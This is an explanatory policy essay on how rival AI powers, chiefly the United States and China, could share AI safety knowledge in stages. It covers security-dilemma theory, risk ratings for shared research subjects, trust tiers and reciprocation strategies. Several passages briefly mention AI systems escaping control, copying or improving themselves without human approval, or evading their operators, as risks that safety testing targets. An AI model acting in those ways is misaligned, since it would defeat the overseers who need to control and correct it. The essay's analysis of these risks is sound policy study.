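# Graded technical cooperation between rival AI powers: what is shared, through which channels, and whether it has reduced risk

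## Why rivals exchange technical knowledge about AI

Technical cooperation between rival artificial intelligence (AI) powers is joint or parallel work on the science and engineering of AI safety by states that also compete to lead in AI. The rivalry is sharpest between the United States and China, which build the world's most advanced AI systems. It is milder between the United States and the European Union, allies whose companies and rules often conflict. The work ranges from scientists writing papers together to official talks between governments, such as the talks on AI that Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026. Rivals may share little at first and more later if each finds that the other keeps its promises.

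### The security dilemma, misperception and escalation

No world government enforces agreements between states. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that, as a result, many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, whatever it intended. This is called the security dilemma. One of his examples is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built a powerful navy of its own, Britain saw it as a threat. Jervis thinks the British judged the German navy correctly but failed to see how their own fleet affected Germany.

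Jervis models the problem as a game in which two players each cooperate (C) or defect (D). In the Stag Hunt, each player ranks the outcomes CC, DC, DD, CD from best to worst, with the player's own move written first. Both players want mutual cooperation most, and a player defects only from fear that the other will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the ranking is DC, CC, DD, CD, so even a player without that fear gains by defecting, and in a single round defection is the only rational move. Repeated play makes cooperation possible. In both games the worst result is to cooperate alone, and Jervis holds that fear of this result drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that can survive a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does instead of defecting first. This is much of the reason for starting small, because a state needs only limited trust in its rival if losing the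 first thing it shares would do it little harm.

Mistaken beliefs make the fear worse. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) uses "misperception" mainly for wrong beliefs about another state's actions, capabilities or intentions, but also for miscalculated consequences and misjudgments of how others will react. During the Korean War, as American troops moved towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger of China intervening to defend itself, because it understood that the United States did not threaten it. When China did intervene, American leaders still believed it had had no reason for alarm, so they wrongly concluded that only unremitting hostility could explain the intervention. Jervis judges that, overall, states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, though either error can lead to war.

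RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study of how to manage escalation, defines it as a rise in the intensity or scope of a dispute that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. In deliberate escalation, a state crosses the threshold on purpose to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. In accidental escalation, someone makes a mistake, such as bombing the wrong target or straying over a boundary. In inadvertent escalation, a state does what it meant to do without realising how its enemy will interpret the act. Deterrence works against deliberate escalation, clearer thresholds against inadvertent escalation, and training and discipline against accidents. Technical exchange between rivals could plausibly help with accidents and misreadings, but it offers much less against a government that has decided to escalate.

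AI makes it harder to tell an accident from a deliberate act, because a machine's error can look like something a person ordered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about military systems and adds that some uses of automation may leave less time to check what happened. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relays a similar warning that if one country mistook another's military AI accident for aggression, the two would find it exceedingly difficult to de-escalate. These warnings about what could happen explain why governments might want a way to question each other quickly, but they leave open whether the answers would be believable.

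### Forms of cooperation and channels for it

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) divides cooperation into coordination and collaboration. Coordination means that parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and pursue them separately, while collaboration means that they do the work together. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU coordinated when they signed the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, which affirmed a shared intent to use AI for good. The joint testing exercise run by the American and British AI safety institutes was collaboration. Scholars disagree on these definitions, as the paper acknowledges, but the distinction matters in practice because coordination does not require rivals to give each other access to their laboratories.

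An AI safety institute is a government-backed body, whatever its official name, that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Much of its work is model evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, often before release. Such institutes are useful for cooperation with a rival because they employ people who work for the state and can follow the technical arguments.

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, officials represent their governments. In Track 1.5 talks, officials attend in an unofficial capacity alongside private experts. Track 2 talks involve only private experts. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), explains that informal talks let participants go beyond their governments' talking points, try out ideas and keep communicating when official talks collapse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites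 a Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons that American think tanks ran with Chinese counterparts from 2004 to 2019, with serving officials and military officers present. For AI, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) points to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track 2 series between scientists, and observes that cooperation typically begins with sustained dialogue. However, nobody in informal talks can commit a government, and USIP's experts find that these talks succeed most when they have some connection to official policy.

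A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a notification or a rule of conduct, meant to make a rival's behaviour easier to read and predict. Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, writes that the term entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed on voluntary notification and observation of major military activities. *Military confidence building measures*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the short-term aim as correcting inaccurate perceptions of another state's military motives, which closely matches the problem Jervis describes. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, lists measures that participants drew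 up for AI, including crisis hotlines, incident sharing and the sharing of evaluations. Puscas concedes that such measures have not always succeeded. Some governments also worry that they will take the place of binding rules, and insist in UN talks on autonomous weapons that they must not.

### Why a state might help its rival

Some dangers cross borders, and no state can manage them alone. Bucknall and colleagues cite, for example, agreements between the United States and China to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency. An AI system that escapes control in one country could also do damage in another, which would then depend on safety work it had no part in.

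A leading state may also choose to share a safety device with its rival. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest, as an AI counterpart, a technique that reliably reduced the risk of a system copying or improving itself without human approval. The comparison holds only if engineers can separate the technique from the rest of the model as cleanly as weapons designers could separate the device from the rest of the weapon.

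Rivals also exchange technical knowledge to become more predictable to each other. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, with sensors of an agreed resolution, so that each could see just enough to be less afraid. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, applies this idea to AI in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He argues that leaders who know nothing of a rival's testing and safeguards will assume it has abandoned safety in order to win. He does not ask American officials to take Chinese assurances on faith. He claims only that in a long technical conversation it becomes hard to hide whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Such conversations increase confidence in the rival's understanding but not in its intentions.

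Rivals also sometimes cooperate to share costs, as the American and Russian space agencies did on the International Space Station. Bucknall and colleagues also mention ITER, the multinational fusion project, but note that it is nine years behind schedule and that private start-ups look likely to overtake it. Cost sharing is probably the weakest reason for rivals to exchange knowledge about AI, because the states with the most to share are also best able to pay for their own research.

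Researchers in the United States and China collaborate with each other more than those of any other two countries. They do so to work with colleagues who have the right expertise, rather than to promote strategic stability. Companies in the two countries also cooperate, to secure supply chains and market access. Much of this unofficial exchange therefore continues even if a government refuses official exchange.

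The two sides may disagree about whether cooperation requires trust before they discuss its substance. Xiao Qian (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that Western security thinking treats trust as something that rules and transparency gradually produce, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats it as a precondition. If so, an American offer to start with transparency can sound in Beijing like a request to give something up first. Xiao therefore proposes narrow, technical cooperation on risk, such as exchanging information on system failures, to reduce miscalculation rather than to create trust. Sheehan, writing from Washington, reaches nearly the same position, though agreement between two policy scholars does not mean that the two governments agree.

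### Why a state might refuse

A government that leads in AI could lose some of its advantage by cooperating with a rival, even on safety, because safety research can also improve capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models both safer and better at their tasks. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two possible harms. Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones, or it might help the laggard catch up with the leader. American joint ventures in China significantly boosted the Chinese technology industry, especially semiconductors. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and the laboratory's first head later founded a leading Chinese AI company. The same laboratory produced deep residual networks in 2015, a major advance for the whole field, so China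 was not the only one to gain, though that would do little to reassure a leader worried about its relative position.

Cooperation can also expose a country's infrastructure and computer systems to its rival. Researchers who estimate how an AI system might attack a country's digital infrastructure may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which would also help an attacker. If one side grants access for joint work, the other could use it to plant a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) or misuse shared computers.

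The rival may also not want safety at all. It might keep talks going while it catches up, or attend them chiefly to learn. USIP praises informal dialogue for its candour and its insight into another government's motives, but an intelligence service would value these just as much. Sheehan, who favours talks, warns against letting China trade safety promises for looser American controls on chip exports, and says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials want nothing else. On the Chinese side, according to Xiao, people widely believe that American talk of security hides an intent to contain their country's development. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) describes how such distrust leads even states ready to return a genuine concession to suspect that a friendly gesture is meant to make them lower their guard.

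The hardest objection to answer is that talks may give false comfort. Even if they go well and everyone in them is sincere, leaders cannot bind their successors, and a state that has relaxed is in danger if the other later turns aggressive. Better information does not solve this problem by itself. In the 1988 article, Jervis imagines statesmen listening in on an adversary's private deliberations. This could correct their errors, but an adversary who knew about it could stage the deliberations, so the statesmen could not safely believe what they heard. A technical dialogue offers a limited version of the same access, and officials may come home from it calmer but no better protected.

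Sometimes, too, the conflict is real. Jervis gives the example of the United States and Japan in the 1930s. Their mounting threats revealed incompatible goals more than they created them, and understanding each other better would not have reconciled the two countries over China.

Which of the two cases holds depends on whether the rival acts from fear or from ambition, and outsiders can rarely tell. Jervis stresses that behaviour alone seldom reveals the motive, since both can produce the same hostile acts. Elsewhere Jervis advises governments to choose policies that will not fail disastrously if their guess about the rival is wrong. Sharing by degrees fits that advice fairly well, because a state can share only what it could bear to see misused, watch what happens, and then share more or stop. This limits what a rival can take, but it does not prove that the rival's statements about its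 own laboratories are true, so those statements can still give false comfort.

### Trust tiers, buffers and the choices they involve

"Trust-tiered cooperation" and "buffer zone" describe such arrangements but are not established doctrine in AI policy. Bucknall and colleagues define their other terms carefully but do not define these two. A trust tier means a level of access to people, information or systems, with conditions for gaining and losing it. A buffer means a person, body, place, technical barrier or physical distance between rivals that limits what one can take from or do to the other.

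"Buffer zone" has an older, territorial meaning. UNODA lists UN buffer zones beside demilitarised zones as a military measure. Jervis writes that when states try to control or neutralise the land along their borders, they can alarm others, who see their own vulnerability increase. This warning seems to apply to AI too. A side that owns and staffs a testing laboratory may regard it as neutral ground, while its rival may see it as a forward position.

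Anyone who sets up graded cooperation between rivals has to choose subjects whose benefit to safety clearly outweighs what they add to a rival's capabilities. They must decide who may see what and what conduct earns or loses wider access, and find out whether there is an intermediary both sides accept. They also need to decide which discussions to assign to officials and which to scientists, and how the scientists' conclusions will reach someone with authority. They need a line for reporting serious AI events, staffed on both sides by people who can tell an accident from an attack. Before the first meeting, they should write down what result would persuade them that the exchange had failed, because they can easily mistake the fact that talks are continuing for evidence that they are working.

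## Choosing which technical subjects to share

Governments and universities already screen international research, but mostly by looking at who takes part. Academics check a partner's name against sanctions lists, ask about military links and consult export-control lists. Companies report certain foreign investments to a screening committee. Bucknall and colleagues argue that few of these checks consider the technology itself. Two laboratories can pass them all and still not know whether a particular safety project would harm either country. The researchers therefore propose rating each subject against four risks.

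### The four risks

Joint safety work may advance the global frontier, meaning the most that any AI system can do. This can happen because safety and capability often improve together, or because a safety advance makes a system fit for wider use. Such an advance is a problem for a state that would prefer to have the new capability to itself. If the capability is dangerous enough, the danger is also a reason for everyone to avoid the research, even alone.

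The work may also help the rival catch up. The rival might make better use of the results, or learn from knowledge and equipment that the leader supplied only for the project. If the leader shares a technique that it already uses in secret, the rival catches up without any improvement in the world's best systems. A discovery new to both sides could improve those systems without changing the gap between the two sides.

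The other two risks, which lie partly outside AI, are that cooperation can expose sensitive information about another strategic technology, such as a country's computer networks, and that it can give a rival a chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete. It omits the danger that talks will create a false sense of security, which choosing subjects carefully does little to remove.

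### Why verification and shared protocols come out best

Bucknall and colleagues assess the four risks in four research areas where rivals already cooperate or prominent advocates want them to.

| Research area | Advances global frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
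| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

A verification mechanism is a technical procedure for checking a claim about an AI system or the resources behind it. A verifier takes a model and a dataset and confirms or refutes the claim that the developer trained the model on that dataset, whereas an evaluator might try to discover what the training data was. Because verification starts with a specific claim, the partners can restrict the work to facts that both already know. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used, for example, probably does nothing to make models more capable.

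Verification is one of the safest areas to share, but it still carries risks. Model checking, a mathematical way of exploring the states a system can reach, could uncover properties that the developer did not know about. Inspectors who enter a data centre to count chips will also see its security systems. A rival that helps write a verification tool could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also point to proposals for hardware that does not depend on the design of the chip it monitors. However, they judged in 2025 that formal proof methods were inadequate for language models and that hardware for tracking computing use was at an early stage. Neither side therefore had much verification technology to offer yet.

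Protocols are written procedures and best practices. They include rules for reporting AI incidents, safety frameworks that set thresholds of unacceptable risk, and standards for protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Bucknall and colleagues also count joint reviews of the scientific literature, such as the 2024 interim report on advanced AI safety, to which 30 countries contributed, including China and the United States. Protocols score well because the partners are only writing down what they both know. The main danger is political, since states and companies use standards bodies to pursue their own interests. World Trade Organization rules require members to use international standards. When mostly Chinese participants have pushed a standard through, Chinese authorities can cite those rules to justify imposing it on foreign firms. Bucknall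 and colleagues regard such misuse as the exception.

Infrastructure means shared computers and software tools. A computing cluster bought for safety research can train a dangerous model just as well, although each partner might notice what the other runs on it. Software for organising tests is safer to share and probably reveals nothing about national infrastructure. The international network of AI safety institutes used tools of this kind from Britain and Singapore in a pilot exercise.

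Evaluators often use elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's best performance. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers later wrote it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim at, and tests concerning biological or cyber weapons draw on knowledge that governments guard. Tests for false or biased statements have few of these problems.

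Bucknall and colleagues rate the risks of cooperating in each area, but they do not assess the benefits, try to settle which areas are best, or tell rivals to avoid infrastructure and evaluations. The lack of a benefit assessment matters a good deal, because a government that went by the risk ratings alone would choose the least risky subject and might gain very little. Protocols, for example, are safe largely because they contain nothing new, which is also a reason to expect less from them. The ratings are also expert judgements about broad areas. None is higher than moderate, though some projects within those areas would surely rate higher.

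### When a safety method also improves capability

One objection to sharing safety research is that it is often also capability research, as reinforcement learning from human feedback and "think step by step" both suggest. Sheehan concedes that in some areas, working out how to test for a capability is close to working out how to build it. He suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

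The figures are only illustrative, because nobody has a scale for measuring safety. They are also averages. A 2 percent gain in capability spread over every task is tolerable, but the same average gain might not be if it were concentrated in finding software flaws. If the leader already uses the technique, sharing it makes only the rival more capable, and the leader benefits only if it prevents accidents that would have crossed the border. That benefit might be large if the technique stops a system from escaping control, but small if it prevents biased answers, which do most of their damage within the rival's own country. Once a government has shared a technique, it cannot take it back if it misjudged the proportion of safety to capability.

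Refusing to share has drawbacks too, and it protects the leader only if the rival would not have found the method anyway. Sheehan notes that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power, so future safety methods may come from China. Bucknall and colleagues add that elicitation techniques do little to advance frontier capabilities compared with research aimed at capability. The objection to sharing is a good reason not to promise a rival all of one's safety research, but it is much weaker against sharing one technique at a time, when specialists can check whether the protective part works without the rest.

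### Permissive action links

American weapons designers faced that question in the early 1960s with permissive action links, locks that require a code before anyone can arm or launch a nuclear weapon. The United States wanted them mainly because it had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic individual might try to fire one. President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way. On 6 June 1962, in *National Security Action Memorandum No 160*, Kennedy committed the government to buying the locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those that American forces held.

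Permissive action links, a type of safety device for nuclear weapons, became harder to share as their makers improved them. The first links were little more than locks in the control and firing systems, so the United States could withhold sensitive information about the weapons when it shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union. Some later versions encrypt the settings that a warhead needs to detonate properly, and others wreck the weapon if someone tampers with it. To explain one of these later versions, an engineer would probably have to explain a good deal about how the warhead works.

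Much less is known about what the Soviet Union did with the designs. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that Soviet weapons at first had no comparable blocking devices and that these came "much later". He also warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary and rests mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. This makes it hard to establish when Soviet engineers first installed locks, how much they drew on the American designs, or whether the locks ever prevented a detonation.

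The Soviet Union may also have had less need of locks at the time, because its leaders relied on custody. A special directorate of the defence ministry stored warheads separately and would fit them to missiles or aircraft only on orders from the high command. Units checked the codes in those orders against copies sent in advance. Naval weapons were an exception, because crews took custody of them once they were aboard ship. In the second half of the 1960s, army missile crews also took charge of silo-based missiles with the warheads already in place. Locks would have been more useful to these crews than to warehouse guards, but by then the American disclosure was several years old.

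Moscow did not share similar information about its own controls in return. Podvig writes that it never tried to explain the basic principles of its nuclear command system to the United States, although that system emphasised retaliation and delay. He thinks such an explanation might have failed anyway, since Americans were sceptical when Moscow promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. As a precedent for AI, the locks are good evidence that a leading state can separate a safety device from a weapon and decide that its rival should have it, though they give little reason to think that sharing the device made anyone safer.

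### What each side already wants to discuss

A subject that is safe to share is still useless if the rival has no interest in it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* looks for shared concerns in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, most of them from 2023 or later. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They included laws, technical standards, government policies and company papers, but left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public. Going line by line, they labeled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each concerned.

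Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap on each topic as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was some agreement but also key differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases. They resolved disagreements by discussion and did not measure how consistently different people had coded the same text.

| Overlap | Risks | Governance |
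|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External auditing; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilots and testbeds |

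Documents from both countries call for standard evaluations of AI systems, but this moderate overlap can conceal a large difference. When a Chinese state-linked think tank tested models on hazardous chemicals, it classed the subject as content security, alongside gambling and pornography. American policy focused on how much more an AI system would help someone build a weapon than the internet already does. Delegates could easily agree that both countries test for chemical dangers while having quite different tests in mind.

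The American part of the sample is also narrow. Of its 189 passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded. The company papers came from only three American developers. The researchers also acknowledge that dialogue is not necessarily most valuable where countries already agree. Two countries that agree about reliability, for example, may have little to teach each other about it. The researchers therefore recommend that governments discuss tests for capabilities relevant to national security, on which the two countries differ more. They would leave reliability, robustness and adversarial testing (in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses) to standards discussions about commercial products.

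Scholars in both countries published their own shortlists in 2026, all of which include some way of assessing risk. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, proposes that government experts exchange testing protocols and methods of reducing risk. It names three dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures such as defective code that could cripple critical infrastructure. Sheehan, at Carnegie, proposes sharing approaches to testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator. From Tsinghua University, Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* proposes technical exchanges on safety evaluation, and Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) proposes common frameworks for classifying and assessing risks.

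Cooperation on reliability failures has nearly as much support. The Brookings pair favor it, Xiao wants exercises in which the two countries work through system failures that either might misread, and Sun lists hallucinations, the false statements that models produce. The 2024 documents also overlapped strongly on reliability, so it looks like the easiest place to begin, at least for civilian systems.

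The lists differ more in emphasis than in content. The two American ones give more weight to weapons and dangerous capabilities. Xiao is more concerned with misunderstanding, and adds work on shared terminology and a way to communicate about incidents whose cause is uncertain. Sun's list is by far the longest. It includes loss of control, biosecurity, deepfakes and terrorists' use of AI, but also unemployment, climate forecasting and ethics, which mostly have little to do with technical safety. On military matters, Sun suggests building on the two countries' agreement that humans must control nuclear weapons, but advises against rushing into technical cooperation. Sheehan also suggests that Americans could learn in return from China's experience with registering and testing models and labelling AI-generated content.

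MacCarthy and Schonander give the fullest account of which subjects to leave out. They would exclude export controls, Chinese access to the leading American models, and any pressure on China to restrict its open-source models. They would still discuss how to secure open-source models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. They would also postpone discussion of red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust, whereas *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* recommends that the governments start seeking agreement on them. These are scholars' proposals, not the governments' official agenda.

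### How the level of detail changes the answer

Labels such as "evaluations" or "biosecurity" are too broad for anyone to approve or refuse. The table below rates a general and a detailed version of each of four subjects. It extends the reasoning of Bucknall and colleagues to cases they do not rate individually, and adds "high" to their scale.

| What one side shares | Advances global frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives opportunities for harm |
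|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident vocabulary: definitions and levels of severity | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Incident vocabulary, plus real reports with system logs | Minimal | Minimal | Moderate | Moderate |
| General evaluation methods: checks that scores are reliable | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Evaluation methods, plus elicitation techniques | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal | Minimal |
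| Biological-weapons tests: which dangers, and what result would stop a release | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Biological-weapons tests: questions, model answers and scores | Minimal to moderate | High | High | High |
| Verification hardware: what a chip should be able to prove | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification hardware: a working design for a particular chip | Minimal | Moderate | High | Moderate |

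A shared incident vocabulary is a protocol, and a common definition of an "AI incident" would let two countries compare their records without revealing what is in them. If they also share real reports, an attacker may learn from the logs which systems failed and how. Among evaluation methods, a check for whether test questions leaked into a model's training data helps a rival measure its models honestly. The rating changes when the methods include elicitation, because techniques for drawing out better performance help the rival improve its models.

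Sharing more detail adds the most risk in biology. A government reveals little by saying that it tests whether models can help make a pathogen, or what result would lead it to delay a release. Detailed results reveal much more, because the questions contain specialist knowledge, the scores give a weapons programme a target, and the successful prompts may help it reach that target. A leak could give all of this to people neither government controls. With verification hardware, two sides can agree, without revealing how their chips work, that a chip should be able to prove how much computing it has done. Sharing a working design exposes the chip and gives a dishonest partner somewhere to hide a backdoor. Technical barriers between the parties could reduce some of these risks, and early experiments suggest that testers can run an evaluation in a secure environment without revealing the test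 data.

Sheehan recommends the same adjustment. If direct technical exchange looks too risky, he would move the conversation to broader approaches to testing. But he also wants the conversation to reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, and generalities are easy to recite. Any official can say that a laboratory tests for biological dangers. Bluffing is harder when a specialist asks how the testers compared people with and without the model's help, or why they chose a particular threshold for delaying a release. Those questions are probably about the right level for a first exchange on biological risk, because the answers need not include any test items. If the partners want more detail, they will have to decide who may see it and on what conditions.

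## Setting levels of trust and access

Once a government has chosen a subject for cooperation, it must decide how much access to give a rival. One way is to rank possible exchanges from least to most revealing and attach conditions to each. No government has adopted the six trust tiers below, which combine proposals from several researchers. However, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the agencies that would have to run a US-China dialogue, predicts a broadly similar layered arrangement. It would take at least one or two years to develop and would start with narrow confidence-building measures on risks both countries already recognise.

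### A ladder of exchange

| Level | What the rival receives | Condition for entry | Evidence for moving up | Trigger for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public documents | Laws, safety policies, published test reports | Each side names an office that will answer questions | Specialists get specific answers that fit the documents | A side stops publishing and does not explain why |
| 2. Shared terms | Definitions, such as what counts as a serious incident | Both offices have technical staff | Both sides classify the same invented cases alike | A side applies different definitions at home |
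| 3. Test methods | How testers design and score a test, without its questions | Specialists have checked the method against the four risks | Each side reproduces the other's scores on a public model | A side uses the methods to build dangerous capabilities, or takes without giving |
| 4. Selected results | Agreed findings about named models | Common methods, and rules on who may read the findings | Findings hold up when others repeat the tests | A side leaks a finding or reports a false one |
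| 5. Joint tests | Work alongside the other side's specialists | An agreed model, site and security plan | Both sides report the same failures, including embarrassing ones | Someone copies restricted material or tampers with a test |
| 6. Models or facilities | Supervised use of an unreleased model, or a visit to a data centre | Approval from political leaders, and checks that do not rely on the other side's word | No higher level; leaders renew access each time | A side copies a model or refuses agreed access |

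Two states can set different levels of trust and access for different subjects. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) favours measured engagement on particular issues. Under that approach, the United States and China might exchange reliability test results but share only public documents on biological weapons.

Even the lowest level requires some upkeep. In June 2026, according to Asia Society, administration officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI safety institute, to pause publication of its model evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. The cause was domestic, but a Chinese official who had been reading the evaluations would have seen only that they stopped. When a trigger for moving down a level is met, a government should therefore ask the other side for an explanation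 and set a deadline for the answer before cutting anyone's access.

Most current proposals sit in the middle of the ladder. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposed in September 2026 that the two governments set up a working group on how each side uses testing. MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange of testing protocols belongs on the same level. Test methods need to be checked before anyone shares them, because a test for a dangerous ability can also help someone build it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes a similar risk in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. Interpretability is mostly safety research, but in a few cases its discoveries have inspired designs that were more efficient without being safer. Efficiency is especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips.

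Selected results can include more than test scores. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, suggests that rivals tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems are. This would help prepare for verification and help each side judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophically dangerous. However, a government that learns it is behind may decide to speed up. Secrecy rules also limit sharing at this level. Under the June 2026 executive order, American agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which models have cyber abilities serious enough for special review. American delegates discussing dangerous results could therefore be unable to say what counts as dangerous.

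Joint tests are common among allies, but they also have a precedent between enemies. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site, after their governments agreed on the equipment and procedures. Bucknall and colleagues say the experiment helped advance arms control agreements.

Visits to laboratories and data centres could be subject to conditions like those in the Open Skies Treaty. Before a flight, the treaty allowed the country to be observed to inspect the visiting aircraft and its sensors, or to supply its own aircraft for the visitors to use. A laboratory could likewise inspect visitors' testing software or require them to use its computers, though the visitors would then have to worry that their hosts had tampered with those computers.

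The United States and China are nowhere near this level. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that it would not publicly release Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown software flaws. It let selected organisations use the model to protect their systems, and by July their number had grown to 150 in 15 countries. MacCarthy and Schonander report that none was Chinese and that Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access.

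Besides distrust, a lack of suitable evaluators could prevent joint testing at the higher levels, even if both governments wanted it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024, so the United States has specialists for this work, but they cannot talk freely about it. Asia Society judges that Beijing still has no evaluator with clear authority over the most advanced models.

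### Small first steps and costly ones

A state that fears cooperating alone would rather the other side moved first. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One state takes a conciliatory step without waiting for a bargain. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*, Osgood wanted this step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the state that takes it, but large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has really changed. If the adversary responds with a comparable step, the first state takes a bigger one. If not, the first state can return to its earlier position without having lost much.

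President Kennedy's halt to nuclear testing is the usual example. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union reciprocated, and within two months the two countries and Britain had signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The Belfer Center counts this as a success for the method, but it is a single case, and it came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, which had given both leaders other reasons to want calmer relations.

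The test halt also had advantages that an AI exchange would lack. Other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, so Moscow did not have to take Kennedy's word, whereas outsiders cannot easily tell that an AI laboratory has stopped doing something. Kennedy could also have resumed testing, but a government cannot take back an AI test method once it has shared it. Graduated reciprocation therefore suits continuing exchanges, such as quarterly briefings or repeated visits, better than single transfers, because either side can at least withhold the next instalment.

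Osgood's steps are weak evidence of trustworthiness because they are so safe that a state planning to cheat could take them too. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) focuses on costly signals, which are gestures that expose the sender to real loss. Its main result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The gesture must be risky enough to deter an untrustworthy state but not a trustworthy one. Kydd's historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, for example, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, whether or not NATO reciprocated.

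A gesture of the right size may not always exist, and some scholars think the security dilemma is too severe for one to work. Yoder and Haynes (2020) noted that there was little empirical work on this question, tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, and found strong support for it. The result is encouraging, but it does not settle much about Washington and Beijing, because governments have much more to lose than people in a laboratory.

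A government risks almost nothing by publishing a list of AI safety principles. It would risk more by disclosing a serious failure in its country's leading model before anyone else had found it, or by letting the rival's specialists choose which released models to test. Either step could embarrass an important company, and a government that had neglected safety would have more failures to hide.

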